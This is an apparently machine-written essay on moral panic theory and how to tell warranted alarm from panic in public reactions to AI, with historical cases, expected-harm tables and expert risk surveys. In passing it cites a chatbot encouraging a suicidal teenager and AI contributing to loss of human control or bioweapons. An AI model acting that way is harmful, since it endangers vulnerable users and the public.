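# Warranted alarm and moral panic in public reactions to AI harms

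## What a moral panic is

A moral panic is an episode in which public concern about a supposed threat to society's values far exceeds the harm the threat does. British sociologists developed the idea around 1970, mainly to explain the reaction to drug-taking and rowdy teenagers, and journalists and politicians later adopted the phrase. It now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of confiding in a chatbot, and the parents make the conversations public. Some readers conclude that a company has sold a dangerous product to children and that the law ought to stop it. Others reply that teenagers died by suicide long before chatbots existed, that millions of people use the product without harm, and that the country is overreacting to a new technology, as it periodically does. Both sides can point to something true, which makes it hard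 for an onlooker to tell who is right.

### Clacton, Easter 1964

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the idea of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which traced the British reaction to the young Mods, who rode scooters and cared about clothes, and Rockers, who rode motorbikes and wore leather. The trouble began at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast, on the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. Shopkeepers were short of trade, the young visitors were bored, and a rumour spread that cafés were refusing to serve them. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. Some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested ninety-seven people and charged twenty-four, only about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. One charge concerned an ice-cream worth seven old pence. The local estimate of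 the damage was £513.

On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading place. The *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" and the *Daily Mirror* ran "Wild Ones Invade Seaside". Cohen compared these first reports with court records, local newspapers and what he and other witnesses had seen at the resorts, and he sorted the distortions into three categories.

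The plainest distortion in the press coverage was exaggeration. Reporters wrote of sieges and screaming mobs, and if someone overturned one boat, they wrote that "boats" had been overturned. After the next holiday weekend, the *Daily Express* described the beaches at Margate and Brighton as smeared with blood and violence. The recorded violence at Margate amounted to little more than two stabbings, which Cohen does not dismiss, and a man dropped on a flower bed. One story spread especially well. A boy told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, which seemed to prove that the hooligans were too rich for fines to matter. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account, but someone was still repeating the story to Cohen at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

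Cohen's other headings were prediction and symbolisation. Nearly every report assumed that the fighting would happen again, and television interviewers asked youths about their plans for the next holiday. The press also reported when nothing happened, and the *Mirror* headed its story on one quiet weekend "Hastings – Without Them". The word "Mod" had come to mean a delinquent, and a scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to rouse hostility. People said they did not want "another Clacton".

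*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) recounts how police, courts and politicians then became quicker to see signs of widespread delinquency, local worries became national, and calls for harsher measures followed. Parliament toughened a drugs bill that was already under way and passed a criminal damage law in direct response. Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as an attempt to solve the problem.

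From this case he drew a general sequence, which Critcher divides into six steps. A condition, an event or a group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The media present it as a stereotype. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions on it. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities devise new ways of coping or, more often, return to old ones. Finally, the perceived threat fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. The sequence can stop or change course at any point.

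Four groups drive a moral panic. The mass media matter most at the start. Moral entrepreneurs, a term Cohen took from the American sociologist Howard Becker, are people or groups who campaign to have something treated as a threat or a wrong. The authorities can police and punish. The fourth group is the public, in whose name the others act. The people Cohen talked to could doubt the press and still accept its basic picture. All four blame the folk devil, a person or group they make into a symbol of the threat.

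Cohen also claimed that a reaction can worsen the trouble it condemns. Newspaper forecasts of fights between Mods and Rockers, for example, might help cause them. At Clacton, the older rivalry between Londoners and local youths had mattered more than the one between Mods and Rockers, which hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Critcher notes that such effects proved hard to demonstrate, and Cohen himself, in a new introduction thirty years later, called the link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book.

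### Five criteria, and two more

Cohen's sequence describes how a panic unfolds. To decide whether a given outcry is a moral panic, most writers turn to the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda. Their book *Moral Panics* (2009, first published in 1994) defines one as a scare about folk devils in which the fear or hostility is out of proportion to the actual threat, and gives five criteria. The first is rising concern about a group's conduct, which polls, press coverage and lobbying can show. The second is hostility, in which people come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. The third is some consensus, at least within a sizeable part of society, that the threat is real and that the group's wrongdoing causes it. The fourth is disproportionality, meaning that the threat draws more concern than its harm justifies. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the episode flares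 up and dies down quickly.

These criteria are hard to apply to the chatbot case. Concern, hostility and consensus would also mark the public response to a genuine scandal, and most news is volatile. Disproportionality is therefore almost the only criterion that distinguishes a panic from a justified outcry, but it is also the one critics dispute most, because they doubt that anyone can measure it fairly.

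The other criteria help show where AI fits the classic pattern badly. Consensus is harder to reach than it was in 1964. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that a small press and a fairly united establishment could then give the impression of one national voice, whereas today counter-experts dispute alarming claims and the accused answer back, so a panic often turns into a quarrel between two camps. The folk devil criterion also fits AI poorly. Cohen asked why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed by white youths in London in 1993, never set off a full panic about police racism. Part of his answer was that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, which the police were not. It also needs a victim with whom the public can identify, such as a dead teenager with a grieving family. A technology company with lawyers and lobbyists is hardly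 a soft target, and by Cohen's reasoning a lonely adult who falls in love with a chatbot would make a better folk devil.

Garland thinks the list of five leaves out two things essential to Cohen's idea. One is a moral dimension, particularly the soul-searching that goes with these episodes. The other is the belief that the conduct is a symptom of something larger, that "it's not just this". His example is the reaction to a run of fatal shootings of young people in south London early in 2007. Tony Blair, then prime minister, insisted that the killings were not a metaphor for the state of British society. Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, treated them as one, and went on to mention obesity, asthma, binge drinking and the shortage of organ donors. In a poll that month, 80 per cent of voters agreed that family breakdown and poor discipline at home were partly to blame for gun culture.

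Both features are easy to imagine in the chatbot case. A complaint that a program failed to send a suicidal boy to a crisis line is about a defect. If people treat the same death as proof that society has handed its children over to machines, their complaint has the moral charge and wider meaning that Garland describes. This larger claim may be true, since some incidents really are symptoms of a wider problem, but it needs its own evidence.

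British and American writers disagree about who drives a panic and who benefits. In the classic British study, *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and his colleagues examined thirteen months of alarm about "mugging" in 1972 and 1973. They argued that street robbery had not increased, a claim the criminologist P. J. Waddington later disputed. Hall and his colleagues thought newspapers took their picture of crime from police and judges, put it into popular language, and presented it back to the authorities as public opinion. In their view, this helped those in power by winning public support for a more coercive state. Writers in the American tradition, usually called constructionists, focus on campaigners and how they press their claims. Goode and Ben-Yehuda give elites a marginal part and attribute most panics mainly to popular anxiety combined with agitation from the middle ranks of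 society, including professional bodies, religious groups and activists. Someone who followed Hall would ask what a government or large firm gains from an outcry over AI, while a constructionist would start with the advocacy groups and check their figures.

### Real problems, and a way to win an argument

Cohen says that calling something a moral panic does not imply that nothing is wrong, though newspaper readers often take it that way. The label applies when people have exaggerated a problem's extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. Some panics are about things that do not exist, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda give the satanic abuse of children and abduction by aliens as examples. They also discuss the American scare over methamphetamine, which they regard as a harmful drug, though the press exaggerated its dangers with claims such as instant addiction.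 In the 1980s, a campaign in the United States claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. That number was far too high, but the campaign's best-known activists were parents whose son had been murdered.

The death of Leah Betts, an eighteen-year-old who collapsed after taking an ecstasy tablet in 1995, is the closest parallel to the chatbot case. Cohen describes how her parents became instant experts, whom nobody could contradict without seeming heartless, and how the coverage kept repeating that "it could be your child". Nobody disputed her death, but the claim that every young person who took the drug faced the same danger needed checking, and a single case cannot settle that.

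People also use the phrase as a tactic in public debate. When Garland searched for it on Google before a talk in 2007, he found 1,230,000 entries, and he describes it as a stock reply to exaggeration in any public argument about risk. Outsiders nearly always apply the label, because people in a moral panic do not believe that they are in one. It tells them that they have lost their sense of proportion, and a speaker can use it without checking any figures. Sociologists have also been selective with the term. Cohen concedes that they have mostly applied it to conservative causes, and Garland reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 several experts on moral panics declined to use it, although they could see that the reaction fitted the model in most respects. He suspects that they found it indecent amid so much grief.

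Cohen calls the opposite failing denial, and his examples include children in British residential homes whose complaints of abuse met with disbelief and a cover-up. Garland points out that sociologists have no category for a reaction that is about right, even though every charge of panic assumes that one is possible. This report calls such a reaction warranted alarm, meaning concern whose strength, target and proposed remedy fit the evidence about a harm, including the uncertainty in that evidence. The parents alarmed about chatbots could be right about the danger but wrong about its cause, or right about both but in favour of a law that would not help.

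### Three levels of concern about AI

Identifying the target of alarm takes particular care with AI, because the word covers so much. A narrow harm is damage traceable to a particular product, use or site, such as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, an app makes fake nude pictures of classmates, or a data centre raises a town's power bills. Broad anti-AI sentiment is dislike or fear of AI as such, whatever the product or use. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI will cause deaths or loss of human control on a vast scale, up to human extinction. A person can hold any one of these concerns without the others, and each has to be judged separately. Anger at the chatbot's maker may be entirely warranted, while the same anger at software that reads X-rays is unfounded.

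Catastrophic risk is the hardest AI harm to fit into moral panic theory, which was developed from a study of seaside scuffles. Garland separates moral panics, which involve disapproval of a threat to a moral code, from fearful uncertainty about material hazards such as global warming or nuclear disaster. Cohen similarly did not count the British scare over mad cow disease as a moral panic, but he allowed that the distinction would fade if people came to see risk-taking as a moral offence rather than a technical matter. People who accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives are making that kind of moral charge, which can lead to hostility and folk devils whether or not the danger is real.

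## Testing whether concern exceeds the harm

Anyone who calls an alarm a moral panic has to show that the concern is larger than the harm. But harm is measured in deaths, injuries and lost money, while concern is measured in headlines, poll answers and new laws, and nobody has a rate for converting one into the other. P. J. Waddington, a criminologist who disputed Stuart Hall's reading of the British mugging figures, raised this objection in 1986. He wrote that without clear criteria of proportionality the label is "no more than a value judgment" (quoted in Hamilton, *Moral panic revisited*). It then conveys only the speaker's opinion that the problem isn't serious enough to deserve so much concern.

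### Four indicators and a list of clues

Goode and Ben-Yehuda answered Waddington with four indicators of disproportion, which Hamilton sets out and adopts. None of them requires working out how much concern a given amount of harm warrants.

One sign of a panic is that campaigners or newspapers have invented the figures or the whole threat. Early in the twentieth century, American newspapers reported that Asian gangs were kidnapping country girls and forcing them into prostitution. In 1910 Congress made it a crime to help a woman cross state lines for that purpose. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody found any case of the kidnapping that the papers described.

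More often the threat exists but someone has grossly exaggerated its size. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite the recent American campaign against sex trafficking as an example. A State Department official estimated that 50,000 victims entered the United States each year, and Congress wrote the number into a law in 2000. Years of searching then found very few. One Dallas charity spent a year alerting hospitals, police stations and shelters, and found three victims. This is weaker evidence than the two sociologists think, because victims who are held in hiding or fear deportation do not come forward. A low count is much stronger evidence of exaggeration when victims or their families have every reason to report the harm, as the parents of a kidnapped child do.

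The third indicator is that the public pays far more attention to one harm than to another that is equally bad or worse. Hamilton finds this test particularly useful and gives the example of how the public treats illegal and legal drugs. A sharper case, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda take from the sociologist Barry Glassner, is the American alarm over "road rage". It drew more concern than drunk driving at a time when aggressive drivers killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and drivers with raised blood-alcohol levels were involved in roughly 16,000 deaths. The comparison shows that the two reactions were inconsistent, but not whether Americans worried too much about road rage, too little about drunk driving, or both.

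Finally, concern can change over time without a matching change in the harm, as when attention to a constant threat soars. Between 1937 and 1950, a dozen American states and the District of Columbia passed laws against "sexual psychopaths", usually after a few terrible crimes in quick succession. Drawing on the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that neither the fear nor the law followed a rise in sex crime in any of these places.

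This last indicator can mislead in two ways. First, trends are easy to misread. Waddington argued that Hall and his colleagues, in denying that street robbery had become dramatically worse, confused the rate of change with the size of the change. If robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100, the growth rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the second increase is larger. Second, a society may have neglected a harm for a long time. Children were abused in their own homes before campaigners drew attention to it, and Garland thinks that people would have condemned the abuse once they could see it, with or without hysteria. Timing alone would make the reaction to any newly discovered old wrong look like a panic.

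Goode (2008) added a looser list of clues in *Moral panics and disproportionality*. He suspects a panic when the press or rumour spreads atrocity stories that prove false, when people cite an unusual bad outcome as typical, and when reporters and legislators do not look for evidence that the feared harm is really happening. His other clues are heated words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "scourge", bills that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees, and activists who find a way to tie their own cause to the alarm.

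Some of these clues are more useful than others. False stories and untypical cases bear directly on whether people have the facts wrong. Cohen gives the example of James Bulger, a two-year-old murdered by two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool in 1993. The press and politicians treated the killing as a symbol of everything wrong with Britain, including a new breed of violent children, although children who kill children were extremely rare and their number was not growing. Cohen adds that an explanation drawn from too few cases leads to injustice because the authorities then target too many people.

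The vocabulary, the bandwagon and the emergency bills are evidence only of how alarmed people are. Doctors use the word "epidemic" for real epidemics too, and activists join good causes as readily as bad ones. Goode allows for this by saying that most of the clues only make a panic possible or likely.

### Fifty thousand abductions

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s is a good case for working through the numbers. It grew after a boy, Adam Walsh, was abducted and murdered in Florida in 1981. As Critcher recounts, Congress set up a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984. The campaign's total of 1.5 million missing children a year included runaways and children taken by a separated parent as well as those kidnapped by strangers. The sociologist Joel Best (1987), in *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*,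 found that campaigners built their case on a broad definition, horrific examples and large estimates. They reached their total with the broad definition while using murders to illustrate what had happened to the children it counted. According to the Center on Juvenile and Criminal Justice, an American research and advocacy group, polls found that most people thought strangers had taken the majority of missing children.

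The figure to check is therefore the number of children taken by strangers. Activists' estimates ranged from 4,000 to 50,000 a year, and the highest became the best known. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Child Find, the country's oldest missing-children organisation and once a strong supporter of the 50,000 estimate, now put the number below 600. The FBI had 67 cases for 1984. According to the blog Boing Boing (2015), an official study later estimated that 115 children suffered a "stereotypical kidnapping" in 1999 and that 40 of them died. The term meant a grave abduction by a stranger or slight acquaintance, who might hold the child for ransom, intend to keep the child or commit murder.

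| Children abducted by strangers in a year | Reported by | Factor by which 50,000 exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 67 (FBI cases, 1984) | Los Angeles Times | about 750 |
| Under 600 (Child Find's revised estimate, 1985) | Los Angeles Times | more than 83 |
| 115 (official estimate, 1999) | Boing Boing | about 435 |

Even the activists' lowest estimate, 4,000, was about thirty-five times the 1999 figure. Rough arithmetic at the time would have shown that the highest, 50,000 a year, was far too high. The United States then had some 63 million people under eighteen, so 50,000 abductions would have meant one child in 1,260 each year. A large high school would have lost a pupil to a stranger nearly every year, and about one child in seventy would have been abducted before adulthood, so teachers and parents would have known some of the victims.

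The claim was wrong by a factor of at least eighty, and probably several hundred. The range is wide because the three figures measure different things. The FBI's number is a minimum because it covers only the cases in its files, whereas Child Find gave a maximum. The 1999 estimate comes from a different decade and uses a narrow definition. In *Dark Figures and Child Victims*, Best (1989) noted that no single authoritative figure for stranger abductions existed, although several agencies collected data. A campaigner could also reach a figure in the tens of thousands by counting every abduction by someone outside the family, including those by acquaintances and those that lasted an hour or so. But parents were afraid of strangers who take children away for good, and the claim still exaggerated how often that happened.

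It does not follow that Americans were several hundred times too worried, because nobody knows how much worry forty murdered children a year deserve. A psychologist told the Los Angeles Times that parents thought someone was waiting on every street corner to grab their child, but they were not necessarily irrational. A good deal of fear was sensible for anyone who believed the 50,000 figure, and the fault lay with the people who issued it and those who repeated it without checking. The laws may also have been worth passing, since a national register of missing persons can help the police find runaways as well as kidnapped children.

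A defender of the campaign might add that the fear itself kept the numbers down. Hamilton reports that Jock Young, a criminologist who helped launch the idea of moral panic and later criticised its use, argued similarly that some people have a low risk of becoming victims of crime largely because they take elaborate precautions. Precautions could explain a modest gap between a forecast and a count, but hardly one of several hundredfold. Child Find also did not attribute its new estimate to a fall in kidnappings. Attention to the issue declined from 1985, which Critcher links to the media's attacks on the inflated claims. If concern fell because those claims were corrected, they had probably been producing much of it.

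### The dispute over LSD

The missing-children figures were unusually easy to correct, and critics of the whole approach have used harder cases. The sociologists Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders argued in 2002 that disproportionality has such deep problems of definition and method that it is nearly useless as a guide to research. Their test case was the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, which people who write about drugs commonly treat as a moral panic. Cornwell and Linders argued that the reaction was in proportion to the threat.

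Goode replied by listing what Americans had believed about LSD. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had taken the drug, stared at the sun and gone blind. In 1967 *Science* published a poorly designed study that seemed to show that LSD damaged chromosomes. The finding made news across the country, but a careful refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention. The chairman of a New Jersey commission on narcotics had by then called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Alcohol provoked no comparable outrage in that decade, although it damages unborn children and can make drinkers hallucinate or think themselves invincible.

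Part of the dispute is over Cohen's comparison of moral panics to natural disasters. Cornwell and Linders objected that nobody responded to LSD as people do to a burning building. Goode answered that Cohen had meant the comparison loosely, and that it was poor anyway because an earthquake has no folk devil.

Goode's main reply is that the critics contradict themselves. They hold that concern and harm cannot be compared, so nobody can say one exceeds the other, but they also hold that the concern over LSD was a rational response to a real danger. Goode argues that if nobody can compare the reaction with the threat, nobody can conclude that the two match.

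He is right, and the point applies well beyond LSD. People who defend an outcry often say that no one can measure the harm, then call the outcry fully justified. But the reply defeats only half of the critics' case. They can drop the claim that the reaction to LSD was proportionate and still argue that nobody can measure proportion, which is the claim that threatens the concept of moral panic. They can also restate the first claim by comparing the reaction with what people had reason to believe, which requires no tally of the actual harm. Parents in 1967 had heard from a leading scientific journal that an unfamiliar drug damaged chromosomes, and alarm was a reasonable response to that evidence, whatever the drug later turned out to do.

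To show that concern about LSD was disproportionate, Goode has to offer a measure of his own. He complains that editors never asked how many users, and in what proportion, lost their minds or jumped off buildings believing they could fly. That was the right question, but his article does not answer it either. It offers the false stories and the comparison with alcohol. The false stories are good evidence, because an investigator can check whether six men went blind without first deciding how much the public should worry about drugs. The comparison with alcohol is weaker. Far more Americans drank than took LSD, so a fair test would compare harm per user. People also had centuries of experience with alcohol, which was some reason to be more cautious about a new drug.

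So Goode proves that the public believed false things about LSD and that officials made wild statements about it, but how much alarm the drug's real dangers deserved remains an open question. The dispute suggests that investigators can check the claims that make up an alarm, but should not expect to measure disproportion as a single quantity. Cohen argues for checking claims with an invented example. If records showed that about two hundred people a year obtained asylum on false grounds, a politician who said that bogus asylum seekers were flooding the country would be wrong, and both opponents and supporters of immigration could see that. Cohen grants that the politician may simply respond with another claim.

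### What a count cannot settle

Such checks assume that someone has counted the harm correctly. Garland warns that the extent of a problem is never simply "revealed", because people dispute it as they do its causes. Sometimes they come to agree on more or less solid evidence, and sometimes they never do. The sociologist Maneri, who has studied alarms about urban safety in Italy, argues that opinion polls and crime figures, the usual evidence for disproportion, depend heavily on changing practices, priorities and definitions.

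A rise in reports after a scandal may be a result of the alarm, even though campaigners will cite it as a reason for alarm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe how, after someone murdered a small girl in Los Angeles in 1949, newspapers recalled similar crimes from the previous twenty-five years, and reports to the police of men molesting young girls suddenly increased. This was more likely because more parents were telling the police than because more men were attacking children. Hamilton recommends reading official crime statistics alongside victim surveys, in which researchers ask a sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police.

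Some writers go further and conclude that nobody can judge scientifically whether a reaction is proportionate. The Czech political scientist Slačálek argues this in *Morální panika a její kritici*. Garland reports a similar view from Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS and held that a sociologist who finds a reaction excessive is comparing it only with their own picture of the world. Others would keep the term "moral panic" but drop the requirement that the reaction be excessive. David, Rohloff and colleagues explain in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Cohen himself came to speak of "good" moral panics, for instance about torture or genocide, where the public reacts too little. They think Critcher would call that a contradiction in terms. Redefining the term this way avoids the measurement problem, but it doesn't settle whether an alarm is justified, which is what onlookers usually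 want to know.

People sometimes change their minds against their own inclinations, which is hard to reconcile with Watney's position. Child Find depended on public concern about kidnapping, yet it cut its estimate from 50,000 to fewer than 600. Philip Jenkins, a historian who had spent a decade arguing that various threats were overblown, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. He concluded that there was a great deal of it and that the public had neglected the problem. Garland draws a less comfortable lesson from Jenkins's book, that sociologists seldom find a panic where they share the moral concern. What Jenkins found and his disgust at it probably both influenced his conclusion, which is a good reason to ask the same questions of alarms one sympathises with.

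An accurate figure can also mislead if it averages over very different people. Young called this the myth of the equal victim. He argued that general crime rates hide the high risks of particular groups, who often have other troubles that make a crime harder to bear. A fear that looks irrational for the average citizen may therefore be realistic for them. Hamilton accepts much of this but replies that fear with a real basis can still exceed the danger. The same problem arises for any product that is harmless to most of its users and dangerous to a few, so the risk to those few needs a separate figure.

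Some objections, though, do not concern risk. In 1989 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects burning the American flag in protest, and a poll found that 71 per cent of Americans wanted a constitutional amendment to protect the flag. Senator John Kerry later called the proposal an overreaction to "a virtually nonexistent problem" (quoted in Goode and Ben-Yehuda). Hardly anyone did burn flags, but his opponents thought that burning even one was wrong in itself, so the rarity of flag burning did not answer their objection.

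Many complaints about AI are moral objections rather than predictions of measurable harm. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online may object that someone used her likeness without her consent, and that it degrades her. Data showing that few victims fall ill cannot refute her objection, because she never claimed that she would. A householder who says that a data centre's owner should pay for its own power lines is complaining about unfairness, and may be right even if the extra charge is small. Garland observes that analysts who call such people panicked may simply be refusing to take a moral view seriously, and that choosing between the views means taking a side on a moral question.

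Moral objections still need some checking. The householder has to be right that the data centre raised the bill. If someone objects to fake nudes because they are made without consent, and also says they have caused a wave of suicides, only the second claim depends on a count. Objections should also be consistent. If people protest when one company uses personal data without consent but not when another does, it is fair to suspect that the first company bothers them for some other reason. Numbers matter again when a legislature has to decide which of many wrongs to deal with first.

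Officials who try to grade AI incidents by severity run into the same difficulty. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Two of these were a mass of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) and the psychological harm that some people suffer through talking to chatbots. Neither case reached "severe" in any single category of harm, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Distress, emotional dependence and violated dignity did not match any of the scale's descriptions. Both cases scored just below "severe" in several categories, but the scale offered no way to combine the scores. The criteria flagged them only because assessors could pool many small incidents with a common cause. A low score may therefore mean that the scale was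 designed for other kinds of harm.

Counting does not help with a harm that has not yet happened. Goode and Ben-Yehuda concede that nobody can determine the objective threat that some conditions pose. Predictions of catastrophe from AI are an obvious example, and they need a different treatment.

### Six questions

None of these authors offers a complete procedure, but their indicators, clues and objections can be combined into six questions to ask about any alarm. The answers should be kept separate, because an alarm may be based on a bad figure and still be right about the danger.

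1. Did it happen? Court records, company logs or a second independent witness can settle this for a single case. One false story discredits that story, and it takes a run of them, with no confirmed case alongside, to discredit the alarm.

2. Is the figure right? It matters who counted, over what period and by what definition. The figure also needs a base rate, meaning how often the thing happens in the population anyway. Among millions of users of any product, some will die by suicide in a given year, and only an excess over the expected number suggests that the product is to blame. For harms that victims tend to hide, a range is more honest than a single number.

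3. Is the case typical? A rare outcome may still be common in some identifiable group, such as users who are already ill, and then the alarm should be about that group.

4. Do equal harms draw less notice? The comparison should be between similar harms, and per person exposed. If one harm does draw less notice, it remains to decide whether people worry too much about the first or too little about the second. With a moral objection, the thing to compare is how people react to the same wrong elsewhere.

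5. Did concern rise with the harm? If concern rose alone, the cause may be a panic or the late discovery of an old wrong. If both rose, it is worth checking whether people were merely reporting more.

6. Do the blame and the remedy fit the cause? American children in the 1980s learned to fear strangers, which was little use to a child who had run away from home or whose father had driven off with him after a divorce.

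## Judging alarm about harms that have not happened

Most of the six questions assume that the harm has already begun. An investigator can check whether a kidnapping took place, or whether concern rose along with the number of kidnappings, because police keep records of cases. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so when one person warns that AI may kill everyone and another calls the warning a moral panic, neither can compare the concern with a count. The critic also cannot settle the dispute by pointing out that AI has not wiped out humanity so far, because all-out nuclear war has not happened either, and few people call the fear of it a panic.

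### Ungar and the risk society

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that this difficulty limits moral panic research as a whole. He drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", which holds that modern societies worry more and more about dangers created by their own industry and technology. Ungar thought that moral panic research, which grew out of familiar kinds of deviance, was poorly suited to newer anxieties about the environment, biology or nuclear power. In Critcher's summary of Ungar's contrast, the old panics were local, often steered from above and apparently curable, whereas the new anxieties are global, often driven from below and without a definitive remedy.

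*Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) sets out Ungar's argument in more detail. In a moral panic, blame falls on a folk devil, whereas institutions facing a technological danger pass the blame around until it comes to rest on the routine practices of some faceless corporation. Officials and experts dominate a moral panic, but in a dispute over risk the experts contradict one another and nobody can settle the matter. Most important here, Ungar concluded that the question of proportion does not arise for a risk, because a risk is always about to become real, while a moral panic exaggerates something that exists.

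Cavanagh applied the scheme to British newspaper coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found the two types thoroughly mixed. The coverage had an obvious folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but newspapers also blamed internet providers and foreign governments. Journalists and police raised the alarm early on, and pressure groups joined later. Predictions did not separate the types either, since Cohen had found that the press in 1964 was forecasting the next seaside fight. The sociologist Sean Hier replied to Ungar in 2003 that people turn risks into moral questions, so a society preoccupied with risk should have more moral panics.

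Fear of an AI catastrophe is just as mixed. Eminent scientists and company heads have issued warnings, as have street protesters, and people blame both a whole industry and a few named executives. Ungar is right that no count of the harm exists, but he goes too far in concluding that nobody can exaggerate a future danger. Many of the claims in such an alarm are about the present. If a newspaper reports that scientists expect AI to destroy humanity, when the typical scientist puts the chance at one in twenty, the report is false whatever happens later.

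### Probability times size

The usual way to compare a possible disaster with an everyday danger is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do. Risk analysts call the result expected harm. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

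Suppose a columnist urges governments to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as road safety. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or 12 million in a decade. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Whether the columnist is alarmist depends on the chance of extinction over the same decade.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Expected deaths | Compared with road deaths |
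|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 1,500 times fewer |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 15 times fewer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | two-thirds as many |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | nearly 7 times as many |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | about 67 times as many |

The columnist is asking for far too much attention if the harm has a one in a million chance of happening, and far too little if the chance is one in ten. The amount is about right at a chance of roughly 1 in 670. The column's tone, its author's motives and the number of people who share it don't affect this calculation.

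Expected harm measures how much a danger matters, but the value of a remedy also depends on how much it reduces the danger. A law that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth would save 80 million expected lives if the chance were one in ten, but only 800 if it were one in a million. A law that did not change the chance would save none, however great the danger.

### Whether a big enough stake justifies anything

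If alarm should be proportional to a harm's probability multiplied by its size, someone can always justify more alarm by claiming a larger harm. If extinction also cancels the lives of a hundred quadrillion people (a 1 followed by 17 zeros) who would otherwise be born, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to 100 million expected lives lost. That is about eight times the number of people killed on the world's roads in a decade. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a vast number of lives in return. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. If this reasoning were sound, no alarm about extinction could ever be excessive, and none could count as panic.

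One reply is to count only people who are alive now. The count can then be at most 8 billion deaths, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. But this leaves out future generations, and many people think their loss is a large part of why extinction would be so bad.

A better reply is that a probability needs evidence behind it before anyone multiplies it by anything, and the mugger has none. Without evidence, equally fanciful stories point the other way: perhaps the AI system that a ban prevents would have stopped a plague that causes human extinction. Tiny invented chances on either side give no reason to act. A campaigner therefore cannot strengthen a weak argument by dwelling on how terrible extinction would be.

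The objection also does not apply to many of the people who worry about AI. They put the chance at several per cent or more, not one in a billion. That is well within the range people insure against, and at that level their argument does not need to appeal to people not yet born. So the dispute is about whether such estimates are reliable.

### What informed people estimate

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports both the average answer and the spread. More recent panels have answered narrower questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts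 in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

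| Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0 to 70% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
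| 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, from AI's "dangerous capabilities" | Mean 21.5% by 2030 |

These numbers look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. The Delphi panel's definition of a catastrophe includes a purely financial loss on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. By that definition, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. Reporting this as "experts see 18 ways AI could end the world" would be wrong. The panel's figures also cannot be added together, because the same event, such as an AI system helping someone build a bioweapon, could fall under more than one kind of risk.

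The 2023 question has the opposite weakness. It gives no date, so two researchers could both answer 5 per cent while one was thinking of the next twenty years and the other of the next thousand. It also covers futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and a minority of very high answers made the mean three times the median. "AI researchers think there is a 16 per cent chance of extinction" is therefore a poor summary. So is "AI researchers think it is unlikely", because many of them gave a probability far higher than passengers would accept for a plane crash.

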